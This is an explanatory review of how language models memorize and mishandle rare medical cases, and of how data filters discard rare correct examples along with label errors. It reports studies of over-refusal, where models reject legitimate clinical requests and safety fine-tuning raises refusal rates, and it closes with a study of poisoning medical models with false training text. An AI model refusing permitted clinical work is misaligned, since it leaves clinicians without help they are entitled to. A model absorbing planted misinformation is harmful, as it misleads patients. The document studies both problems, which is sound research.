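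Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their gate that acted only after the warning pattern had appeared at two tokens in a row. The share of the 166 mathematics problems that the correction spoiled fell from 21.5 to 4.9 percent, but the model reproduced 84.8 percent of its training answers, up from 53.8 percent with the original gate. Much of the benefit came from intervening less often. When the researchers raised the original gate's threshold to make it equally cautious on a Pythia model, both versions spoiled about 3.3 percent of correct tokens. The two-token version reduced copying by 49.0 percentage points, slightly more than the original's 45.4.

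Developers can check what a method has removed by asking for the same fact in new words, with no source text in the prompt. For paraquat poisoning, the question would describe a new patient and ask whether to give oxygen. If the model answered correctly before the intervention but recommends oxygen afterwards, it has lost the ability to apply the rule as well as to recite it.

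## How language models handle rare medical and safety cases

Language models get many rare cases wrong even when nobody has tried to suppress their memorization. Anyone measuring the harm from suppression has to allow for these mistakes, some of which are unrelated to what a model has stored.

### What medical models memorize

In their study of medical language models, Li and colleagues divide memorization into three kinds. Beneficial memorization is accurately recalling medical knowledge, such as guidelines. Uninformative memorization is repeating boilerplate, such as website disclaimers. Harmful memorization is reproducing patients' details or quirks of a dataset.

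For the first two kinds, the researchers sorted the copied passages from the test described earlier. They used a detection tool to find patients' details and checked each hit against the patient's notes. For dataset quirks, they removed answer options from exam questions and asked the models to fill them in. After fine-tuning on one set of questions, the medical model Med-Llama-3 reproduced 15 percent of the missing options, compared with 6 percent for a general Llama 3 model.

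Training a model on a rare but correct case can be both beneficial and harmful. The record of a patient who recovered after 70 units of insulin in one injection could teach the model a valuable exception but also identify the patient. The study counts some treatment details as sensitive because the therapy is rare or unique.

Li and colleagues also tested whether memorized text survives further training. They took Meditron-7B, a model already trained on medical text, and fine-tuned it on medical questions. Of the passages that either version could reproduce, both could reproduce 87 percent when the test used clinical guidelines and 500-token prompts, and 50 to 76 percent in the nine other settings. The fine-tuned version could still reproduce 59 to 93 percent of the passages that the model could reproduce before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore leaves many memorized guidelines in place,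 but developers can't rely on it to remove private details. These tests measure exact wording, so they don't show whether the model can apply a guideline to a new patient.

In the experiment with Yale hospital records, diagnostic accuracy peaked after seven passes through the training data. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the rate of 30-token matches had risen from 7.5 to 11.6 percent. Early stopping reduced memorization and improved average accuracy. Li and colleagues do not break accuracy down by how rare a diagnosis is, so stopping at the seventh pass may still have made the model worse at some rare diagnoses. They suggest differential privacy and retrieval for sensitive data, but do not test either on rare cases.

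### Accuracy on rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested diagnosis on a sample of 2,000 patient records. Each system received a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and the language models returned up to five ranked diagnoses. The table shows how often the first answer was right. "Ultra-rare" diseases affect fewer than one person in 100,000.

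| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Exomiser, an established tool that ranks genes | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models would still be unreliable if they abstained when unsure. If a model is right in 4.6 percent of cases and answers only the tenth of cases in which it is most confident, at most 46 percent of those answers can be right, even if they include every case it gets right. Jiang and colleagues also found that the small models were badly overconfident on ultra-rare diseases.

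The table overstates the effect of rarity because one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, makes up 35 percent of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases falls to about 10 percent, which is about two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases instead of 9 to 25 times.

The matching program's lead is also uncertain. One curator created nearly all the patient records and wrote many of the disease profiles that the program searches. When the researchers removed every profile entry supported by a patient's own source publication, the program's accuracy on ultra-rare diseases fell to 5.2 percent, well below DeepSeek's.

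Language models may diagnose rare diseases less accurately from a bare list of findings than from full patient records. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. With full records from a Beijing hospital, RaDaR included the right diagnosis in its first five answers for 66.9 percent of patients. With only a list of findings, the figure was 35.1 percent.

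Doctors find these cases hard too. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose five rare-disease cases each, using either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was about 12 percent without help, 28 percent with internet search alone and 49 percent with both. But when doctors using RaDaR were wrong, they reported high confidence 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those using only internet search.

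More experienced doctors did much better than those in the other study when they were compared with DeepRare, a system that looks up rare-disease information. According to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*, DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4 percent of 163 difficult cases, while five doctors with more than ten years' experience averaged 54.6 percent. The two studies used cases and doctors too different to give a single baseline for clinicians.

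### Is the knowledge missing?

A model could fail on a rare disease because the disease barely appeared in its training text, or because the disease is hard to recognize. Researchers disagree about how much each matters. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis of RareArena, a benchmark built from published case reports, found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer. The analysis attributed differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention each disease.

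Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing diseases with similar numbers of cases in their collection. Nearly all of the gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases remained. But the number of cases is only a rough guide to how much text about a disease is in a model's training data, and their closest comparison used just 13 pairs of diseases.

They also argue that, because the matching program does better with the same findings, the models fail to use the evidence they are given. This argument is weak because the program has profiles of every disease in its database, whereas a model needs to have learned them in training. The program's success shows that the cases can be solved, but the models may lack the knowledge to solve them.

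The RaDaR paper provides better evidence that missing training examples cause some failures. The researchers trained a smaller model on real cases, with and without the synthetic cases. Adding synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. Accuracy also kept rising as the researchers increased the synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. This experiment measures the value of a group of examples, so it does not show how much a model can learn from one.

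In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested small models with known training text, so they could count exactly how often each word had appeared. The models had to distinguish a sentence that used a word correctly from one that had another word in its place. Average accuracy rose steadily with the number of times the word had appeared in training. Understanding a rare word is much simpler than recognizing a rare disease, but the counts leave little doubt that these models lacked exposure to the rare words.

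### When the usual answer is wrong

A model can also give the standard answer even when it has learned the relevant facts. To test this, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions, for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each question contains a familiar cue and a detail that makes the usual response wrong. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which often points to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Fifty-three of the questions include the option to seek more information.

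The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48 percent. Five physicians averaged 66 percent. The best models were also overconfident. Their answers were more consistent over 15 runs than their accuracy justified. On a question about taking blood pressure, o1's answer included a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

Missing medical knowledge probably does not explain most of these errors, because at least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question. But the test is small and deliberately artificial, and the models date from 2024. Most of the physicians also got 20 of the questions wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably answered nine of those correctly.

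*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of models from 2025, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but changes the decisive findings, so a different diagnosis is correct. The pairs are designed to catch models that diagnose the first case correctly and then give the same diagnosis for the second.

| System | First case right | Both cases right | Fell into the trap, after getting the first case right |
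|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with retrieval and a memory of past cases | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% |

In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive finding altogether. The models usually seem to have had the knowledge they needed, because the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the changed case fitted the new diagnosis. However, recognizing the right diagnosis when it is suggested is easier than finding it unaided.

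The researchers conclude that more capable models have stronger expectations and so overlook contrary evidence more often. The table gives only limited support for this, since the most accurate model was also the least likely to fall into the trap. The trap rates also cover different sets of cases, because each model's rate includes only the cases it had solved in their original form. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96 percent, but no physicians took the test to provide a baseline.

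*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) reports the same kind of failure on four other clinical tasks, with models reasoning badly even when they had the relevant background knowledge. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a case in which a model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient whose kidneys were failing after heart failure. Fluid is a common treatment for some kidney injuries, but too much can overload a weak heart. A model might similarly know the paraquat rule and still recommend oxygen because the rest of the case looks like an ordinary emergency.

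### Refusing a legitimate request

Some unusual requests sound dangerous. A nurse who asks how to inject 70 units of insulin at once may be treating a patient whose heart has been poisoned, but someone planning a murder might ask a similar question. A model that refuses the nurse is over-refusing, or rejecting a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

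Tests such as XSTest and its successors compare a model's responses to safe requests that sound unsafe with its responses to unsafe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced one successor, XSB, which has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. A companion test covers conversations with several turns.

Safety training can make over-refusal worse. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), the share of difficult but harmless prompts that a model fully refused rose from 26 to 40 percent after additional safety fine-tuning. On a second set, refusals rose from 3 to 12 percent. The model had answered many of these requests before, so the simplest explanation is that it learned to refuse them, not that it forgot the facts.

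A refusal may come from a separate filter rather than the language model. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* reports that Qwen declined two legitimate clinical questions with images and displayed a "content security warning". The wording suggests that such a filter may have blocked the images.

A model might fail to give the right insulin dose because it refuses to answer, even if it has memorized the dose, or because it never learned the dose. These problems need separate tests and different remedies, since a developer who stops the model from refusing might then get a wrong dose. A wrong dose can be harder to notice than a refusal because it may look like a normal answer. Over-refusal tests usually count whether a model answers, so a low refusal rate does not show that its unusual medical advice is correct.

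### Keeping rare rules in documents

Developers can store rare rules in documents instead of relying on a model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Pruning or editing the model cannot delete a rule from the collection. The models edited using curvature also kept nearly all their accuracy on questions that came with a source text.

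Retrieval often helps language models answer questions about rare diseases. In *Assessing and Enhancing Large Language Models in Rare Disease Question-answering* (2024), adding documents from a rare-disease organization improved accuracy by an average of 8 percent on 1,360 questions. DeepRare applies the idea on a larger scale. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, it uses a general language model to direct search and analysis tools, so the developers do not have to train the model on rare cases, of which there are very few.

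A search can fail if the system loses the unusual detail before searching. DeepRare turns doctors' notes into a standard list of findings and searches with that list. On records from three hospitals, it was beaten by 21 to 35 percentage points by RaDaR, which has its rare-disease knowledge in its weights. RaDaR's developers, who ran the comparison, attribute part of the gap to errors in producing the list.

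Some systems search only when the model is unsure, so they can miss a rare exception when the model is confident in the standard answer. Searching every time avoids this problem, but the query still has to include the relevant detail. Even a simple search will find the exception if a patient's notes mention paraquat, but if they only describe a farm worker with a burned mouth and trouble breathing, the system has to identify paraquat as a possible cause first.

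A search program also has to detect when its collection contains no answer. Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding some of the relevant documents. The gap between the two highest scores predicted whether the first result was right better than the top score alone did, but it was the worst of the three signals they compared at predicting whether any relevant document remained. If the paraquat page were missing, a hospital's search program could therefore return advice about another poison, with a score well above the next result's.

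Putting the right text in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. The last system in the *MedEinst* table searches medical databases for evidence that distinguishes between the possible diagnoses. Search and structured reasoning reduced the trap rate from 43.5 to 38.3 percent, and adding a memory built from similar training cases reduced it to 33.8 percent. Those training cases came from the same source as the test, so the memory might help less on cases from other sources.

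Harmful material in retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions, as Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their tests included medical and chemical topics. A page on treating poisoning might have this effect if it also explained how the poison works.

If the list of critical rules is short, a developer could put all of it in every prompt, which removes the need to search. This works only for exceptions that someone has already identified, and the model must still select the one that applies.

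### Which failures come from memorization

Failures on rare diseases are the most likely to come from knowledge the model never stored. The RaDaR experiment supports this, because adding cases improved accuracy most where there had been none. The experiment does not show that the model needed to memorize labels, since many similar cases could have taught it a general pattern.

Most failures on mARC-QA and *MedEinst* cannot be traced to facts the models failed to memorize. The models probably had the necessary facts but followed a more common pattern. Stronger memorization of exceptions might have helped, but neither group retrained a model to test this. Over-refusal comes from safety training or filters, and a failed search comes from the query, the collection or the search program.

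None of these studies applied a suppression method and then tested the model on rare safety instructions. Researchers could ask the original and suppressed models about a new paraquat patient, with and without the rule to withhold oxygen in the prompt. If the original model withheld oxygen in both cases but the suppressed model did so only when given the rule, suppression had probably removed the fact. If neither model followed the rule when it was in the prompt, the problem would be in how the models use information.

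## Can filters tell a rare correct example from an error?

A model cannot memorize a rare case that a developer has deleted from its training data. Large datasets contain errors, so developers often run a filter that scores each example and removes the most suspicious ones. Most filters measure how badly an example fits the rest of the data, and many rare correct cases also fit badly. In their survey, Li and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes discard rare but valid examples as outliers.

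*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) distinguishes mislabelled examples from outliers, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits, and from atypical examples, which are valid but rare. It argues that developers should not automatically discard atypical examples and may need to collect more of them. It also found that researchers had tested most filters only on labels changed uniformly at random. Real mistakes usually follow a pattern; for example, people mislabel a car as a truck more often than as a dog. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight kinds of hard example and found that performance varied with the kind.

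### Loss and margin

The simplest filters use the loss on the recorded label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. An ordinary record whose label has a probability of 98 percent has a loss of 0.02. If the model gives "withhold oxygen" a probability of 4 percent, the paraquat record and the false carbon monoxide record both have a loss of 3.2, so no cut-off removes one and keeps the other. Developers have to apply such a filter early in training, because a network eventually fits most wrong labels, which lowers the loss on them.

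Using one confidence cut-off for every class makes it harder to tell rare correct examples from errors. *CARE* (2026), a paper on long-tailed data with wrong labels, notes that models tend to be less confident about rare classes even when the labels are right. Suppose correct labels typically get a probability of 0.9 in a common class and 0.5 in a rare one. A filter that removes everything below 0.6 would discard most of the rare class but keep a wrong label in the common class that gets 0.7. Separate cut-offs for each class would help, but they would not protect a rare kind of case inside a common class, such as paraquat patients among poisonings.

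Some developers train more on high-loss examples instead of filtering them out, assuming they are hard but learnable. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) note in *Metadata Archaeology* that this quickly stops working when even a few labels are wrong. *TailedCore* (2025) describes the same dilemma in software that checks images of objects for defects. One existing method removed defective images from its reference data but also lost the rare kinds of object, while another kept both the rare objects and the defects.

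Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, get a steadier signal by averaging over training. The margin is the network's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. When a picture of a bird has the label "dog", that picture pushes the network towards "dog", while correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The margin is therefore negative for most of training. The area under the margin, or AUM, is its average over T passes through the data:

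AUM = (1/T) × sum over passes of (score for the recorded label − highest other score)

Pleiss and colleagues choose a cut-off by adding a fake class to the training data. In a dataset with ten classes, they move a random eleventh of the examples into a meaningless eleventh class. The network can fit those labels only by memorizing them, so the AUMs of these examples indicate what to expect from mislabeled ones. The method then removes every example that kept its original label and has an AUM at or below the 99th percentile of the fake class. A second run puts different examples in the fake class so that it can check the ones used there in the first run.

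On CIFAR-100 without added errors, this method removed 13 percent of the images and reduced the error on new images from 33.0 to 31.8 percent. Another filter removed 27 percent and raised the error to 38.2 percent, probably because it discarded hard but useful images. Pleiss and colleagues infer that their method removes few useful examples. Average error is weak evidence for this, because deleting the only example of a subpopulation that makes up one in 50,000 inputs would raise the average error by at most 0.002 percentage points.

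The method also depends on label errors being scattered. When 40 percent of the images in each CIFAR-10 class were labeled as the next class, filtering reduced the network's error rate only from 43.7 to 41.3 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for a network trained on just the correct labels. Each kind of wrong label appeared so often that the network could learn it as a pattern.

### Predictions from models that never saw the example

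A filter can also check whether models trained on other data would predict the recorded label. *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines an example's consistency score as the share of such models that predict its label. This is essentially the second probability in Feldman's memorization formula. In the invented figures, the paraquat and carbon monoxide records both score 4 percent.

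Jiang and colleagues trained up to 20,000 networks per dataset to estimate these scores. Images with low scores were a mixture of exceptions, ambiguous pictures and errors. As the training set grew, accuracy on the lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images fell below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that these images resemble another class, and that more data makes the networks more likely to choose that class. They compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning many regular verbs. More emergency records could similarly make a model less likely to guess the paraquat rule.

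Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied a related method, confident learning, to ten standard test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The method compares recorded labels with predictions from models that did not train on those examples, and estimates how often each true class receives each label. If the estimates imply 5,440 errors, it flags the 5,440 examples whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability relative to the most likely alternative.

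Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it.

| Test set | Flagged and reviewed | Label wrong | Label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (20%) | 221 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 1,650 |
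| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 2,524 |
| IMDB film reviews | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 585 |
| AudioSet sound clips | 307 | 275 (90%) | 32 |

On average across the ten sets, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. One flagged image, correctly labelled as an airplane, showed the runway from the pilot's seat. A developer who deleted everything the method flagged would lose rare correct examples like this one.

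These figures also raise doubt about the CIFAR-100 result of Pleiss and colleagues. Workers confirmed errors in 5.85 percent of the CIFAR-100 test set. If the training images have a similar error rate, fewer than half of the 13 percent that the AUM filter removed were mislabelled. The true test-set rate may be higher, because the workers saw only flagged images.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate errors from rare examples by measuring how quickly a network forgets them:

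1. Divide the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label, including the wrong ones.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
4. After each pass, check which first-half examples the network still gets right. An example's forgetting time is the pass after which the network never again gives its recorded label.

On artificial data, the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly. It did not forget examples from complex groups, whose patterns were harder to learn but well represented.

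The paper's theory explains this with a linear model. Suppose the network finishes the first half with a margin of 30 on each odd record, and each record in the second half can change that margin by 1. For a record with a tenfold insulin overdose, 100 other ketoacidosis records all push towards the normal dose, and their total push of 100 reverses the network's answer. For a rare record with features unrelated to the others, the pushes are in random directions and partly cancel. After 100 of them the total is typically about 10, so the network keeps its answer. After 10,000 the total is about 100, and chance determines whether the network keeps its answer. The theory therefore predicts that a network will forget rare examples too if training continues long enough.

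Maini and colleagues then changed 10 percent of the labels in several image datasets and used AUC to measure how well each signal ranked the wrong labels as more suspicious than the correct ones.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: number of times forgotten | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.781 |
| First half: time needed to learn | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| First half: accuracy throughout training | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
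| First half: confidence throughout training | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Second half: forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

The paper highlights an AUC of 0.94 for forgetting time on CIFAR-10, against 0.58 to 0.90 for first-half signals. That range omits confidence, which scored 0.947 in the paper's own results. Accuracy throughout training also did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-100. The combination was the best signal on all three datasets.

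The stronger evidence for forgetting time comes from deleting the suspicious images and retraining. When CIFAR-10 had added label errors, deleting the images that the network forgot earliest improved accuracy on new images, while deleting those it learned last did little better than deleting at random. Without the added errors, deleting the images learned last was worse than deleting at random. Maini and colleagues infer that many of those images were rare and useful.

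These AUCs compare mislabelled images with all correctly labelled images, most of which are ordinary, so they don't measure how well forgetting time separates rare examples from mislabelled ones. A separate experiment divided CIFAR-100's classes into groups of about 500, 250, 125, 62 and 31 images. Smaller groups took longer to learn, but group size had little relation to forgetting time. This is encouraging, although even the smallest groups had about 15 images in each half, and the researchers added no wrong labels for comparison.

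The method also needs a suitable learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. If the rate is too low, the network learns the second half without forgetting the first, and if it is too high, the network may forget everything.

### Why the filters do not contradict Feldman's theory

Feldman's argument that a useful singleton looks the same as a useless or mislabelled one would rule out filters like these only if the other examples carried no information about the singleton's label. In most of these tests they carried a great deal, because the mislabelled images had thousands of correctly labelled related images.

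In an appendix, Maini and colleagues repeated the artificial experiment with the errors placed in rare groups, where no similar examples contradict them. The network forgot these errors about as slowly as the rare correct examples. Forgetting time therefore indicates whether other data contradict a label, which is different from whether the label is wrong.

A correctly labeled example can also conflict with patterns in the rest of the data. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, first on one half of the data and then on the other. The first-half images it forgot earliest included horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. Their labels were correct, but most airplanes appeared against the sky and most horses on grass, so training on the second half taught the network to rely on the background.

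The filter could keep or delete the true paraquat record, but it will do the same with the false carbon monoxide record. If the network treats paraquat as a separate group, later records will barely affect the answer, so the filter will keep the record. It will keep the false carbon monoxide record for the same reason. If the network treats both patients as ordinary emergencies, thousands of "give oxygen" records will soon reverse both answers, and the filter will delete both records.

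A more accurate model is not necessarily better at telling rare correct examples from errors. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, gave two image classifiers a picture of a deer labeled "cat". A network with 95 percent accuracy took 99 training steps to fit the wrong label, while one with 58 percent accuracy took two. More accurate networks usually learned new correct labels faster. Slow learning is therefore a good sign that a label is wrong when the network's general knowledge is right about the case. But a network that has learned to give oxygen in emergencies would also be slow to learn the correct label for the paraquat case.

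### Comparing examples with known types

Siddiqui and colleagues compare each example's loss throughout training with the losses of examples of known type. They build reference groups of 250 ImageNet images each, including groups of typical images, atypical images, images with added noise and images with random labels. They assign a new image the most common type among the 20 reference images with the most similar loss curves.

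The method correctly identified the type of about 82 percent of test images when choosing among the four types that were easiest to separate. Adding two more types, recognizable images with random labels and images from outside the dataset, reduced accuracy to about 78 percent because their loss curves overlapped with those of other types. Guessing would give 25 percent with four types and 17 percent with six. However, the test used equal numbers of each type, whereas in real data ordinary examples greatly outnumber the rest.

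The reference group for atypical images is also imperfect. Siddiqui and colleagues filled it with the images with the lowest consistency scores, and Jiang and colleagues had found mislabelled images among those. A filter trained on this group may treat some errors as atypical images.

*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) intervenes during training. Atypical and noisy examples look alike under ordinary training, but the model learns them at different rates under targeted augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples it is unsure about. Those rates help to separate the two types. But for a true singleton, altered copies add no evidence about the label. Rewording the paraquat record and the carbon monoxide record would produce two equally consistent sets of copies, one true and one false.

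### How many correct examples a filter discards

Errors are usually a small minority, so a filter that catches most of them can still delete more correct examples than wrong ones. For example, if 10 percent of the labels in half of CIFAR-10 were wrong, 2,500 images would be mislabelled and 22,500 correct. If a filter had an AUC of 0.94 and the suspicion scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 90 percent of the errors would also catch about 18 percent of the correct images. It would remove 2,250 errors and about 4,000 correct images.

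The number of rare examples lost depends on how often the filter flags rare examples specifically. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, of which 2,000 are rare but correct. Its filter catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary correct records. The table uses invented rates to compare three situations.

| Situation | Errors removed | Rare correct records removed | Ordinary correct records removed | Share of removed records that were errors |
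|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 errors; filter flags 20% of rare correct records | 900 | 400 | 970 | 40% |
| 1,000 errors; filter flags 90% of rare correct records | 900 | 1,800 | 970 | 25% |
| 100 errors; filter flags 20% of rare correct records | 90 | 400 | 979 | 6% |

In the top row, the filter removes 1,370 correct records along with 900 errors. In the middle row, the filter cannot distinguish rare records from errors, and it removes nine-tenths of the rare cases. In the bottom row, the filter is as accurate as in the top row but the data contain fewer errors, so it removes about 15 correct records for every error.

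Losing ordinary records does little harm because thousands of similar ones remain, but some of the 400 rare records may be the only examples of their kind. The hospital could see average accuracy improve after filtering in all three situations.

Errors may also be harder to catch among rare cases. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) argues that people tend to mislabel rare cases as common ones, as when a doctor mistakes a rare disease for a familiar one. If three of four paraquat records contain the wrong instruction "give oxygen", the correct record looks like the error, and a filter would delete it and keep the other three.

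### Text, preferences and model judges

Some of these signals also work on text. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues track how confident a model is in each recorded label and how much that confidence varies during training. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, this separates easy, hard and confusing examples but does not show why an example is hard. Maini and colleagues tested second-split forgetting on sentences from film reviews, using the language model BERT. The ten early-forgotten sentences they list all had wrong labels, such as "Lacks depth" marked as positive. Here too, many correctly labelled sentences contradicted the errors.

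Filters for language-model training text usually select for quality rather than truth. One common type, a small classifier, favours pages that resemble reference text such as encyclopedia articles. Another removes pages to which a language model assigns high perplexity. A toxicologist's terse, heavily abbreviated note about paraquat could fail both filters, while a fluent page that wrongly recommends routine oxygen for paraquat poisoning passes. These filters may also remove pages written in dialects or specialist vocabulary that the reference text lacks.

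Preference data, which developers use to train models towards answers that people favour, consist of pairs of answers and a record of which one a person chose. A developer can clean them with a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability of the recorded choice is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer))

Suppose a specialist prefers "withhold oxygen", but the reward model scores that answer 0 and "give oxygen" 3. The model then assigns the specialist's choice a probability of about 5 percent. A filter that drops choices below 10 percent would discard this correction, just as it would discard an accidental click on the same answer.

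Developers can instead ask a language model to judge whether each example is correct. If the model has learned the relevant medicine elsewhere, it can use that knowledge, which the dataset lacks, to distinguish the paraquat record from the carbon monoxide record. But a model that follows the usual pattern, as GPT-5 often did in the *MedEinst* tests, will reject a correct exception.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 20 percent of records independently, a majority vote errs on about 10 percent. If all three learned the same misleading pattern and err on the same records, the vote still errs on 20 percent. Giving the judges the relevant guideline should help more than adding another judge with similar training. A developer could test any of these text filters by planting rare statements that experts have verified as correct and counting how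 many survive.

### Alternatives to deletion

Relabelling keeps the example but can do more harm than deletion when the filter is wrong. Deleting the paraquat record only leaves a model without the rule, but relabelling it teaches the model the opposite. Of the 5,440 ImageNet images that confident learning flagged, most workers preferred the suggested label for 1,428 and the original for 2,524. For the rest, workers thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or could not agree. Automatic relabelling would therefore have replaced more correct labels than wrong ones.

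Siddiqui and colleagues use a softer version that mixes the two labels:

new label = P(clean) × recorded label + P(mislabelled) × model's answer

The method coped well with random errors. At a very high error rate on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was about 59 percent, compared with 47 percent for a method designed for wrong labels. But if it gave the paraquat record a 30 percent chance of being clean and the model answered "give oxygen", the new label would be 30 percent "withhold" and 70 percent "give", so training would favour the dangerous answer.

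A filter works better when experts review the records it flags, because a false alarm then takes some of their time instead of removing a rare example. In the top row of the hospital table, the filter flags 2,270 of 100,000 records. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 190 hours, compared with more than 8,300 for the whole set. Reviewers would still miss the 100 errors that the filter did not flag.

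Reviewers also need to know the exception. Northcutt and colleagues found that some labels were wrong even after all five workers agreed to change them. A doctor who has never treated paraquat poisoning might mistake the instruction to withhold oxygen for an error, so a toxicologist or poison centre should review it. Experts can also disagree about images, as the radiologists did about X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks differed.

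Source records can help show whether a rare example is correct when the dataset alone cannot. The original chart for the carbon monoxide patient might show that a clerk copied the instruction from another row, while the paraquat instruction might come from a published guideline. Checking sources can also uncover errors that look normal, such as a rare disease recorded as a common one, if the original test results are available. These checks require developers to record where each example came from, which is easier when they collect the data than years later.

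Further examples give a model something to generalize from as well as evidence about the label. With the earlier figures of one true exception in 10,000 poisons and one clerical mistake in 1,000 records, a lone "withhold oxygen" record is right only about 9 percent of the time. If a second, independent record of the same poison gives the same instruction, the probability rises to about 99 percent, because two mistakes on the same poison would be very unlikely.

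The new examples must come from independent sources. Two hospitals that copied the same faulty flow chart would provide only one piece of evidence. Copying the existing record, or giving it more weight in training, makes a model more likely to learn the record but doesn't make the record more likely to be true. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* (2026) warns that methods which emphasize every rare or hard example also emphasize poor-quality ones.

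## What learned errors cost, and when an odd example is worth learning

When nobody can tell whether an odd example is correct, a developer has to compare the harm of learning an error with the harm of missing a true exception. In Feldman's model, learning an error does little harm because a mistake on one subpopulation does not affect the others. A model that learns the false carbon monoxide record gives bad advice about carbon monoxide but does no worse on anything else.

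The argument for suppressing memorization is that real models may not keep mistakes separate like this. A language model uses the same weights for every subject, so learning one false claim could change its advice about other poisons, or even its general behaviour. Errors may also be harder to fix than gaps. A hospital that knows the paraquat rule can put it in the prompt of a model that never learned it, but the hospital can't correct an error it hasn't noticed. Some people write false text deliberately, and they can make it common and convincing. If learned errors spread widely, a developer should accept losing some rare correct cases, most of which affect few people, to get a model that is less likely to learn false claims.

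### False medical text

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of language models' training text with medical misinformation. When false claims about vaccines made up 0.001 percent of the text, more than 7 percent of the models' answers were harmful, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news article. Models trained on clean text also give some harmful answers, so the false claims did not cause all of these. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 percent.

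In a test with more false text, the models also produced more harmful content about medical topics that the misinformation did not cover. This is direct evidence against the assumption that errors stay in their own subpopulation. Five standard medical benchmarks did not detect the problem, and neither further training nor retrieval fixed it.

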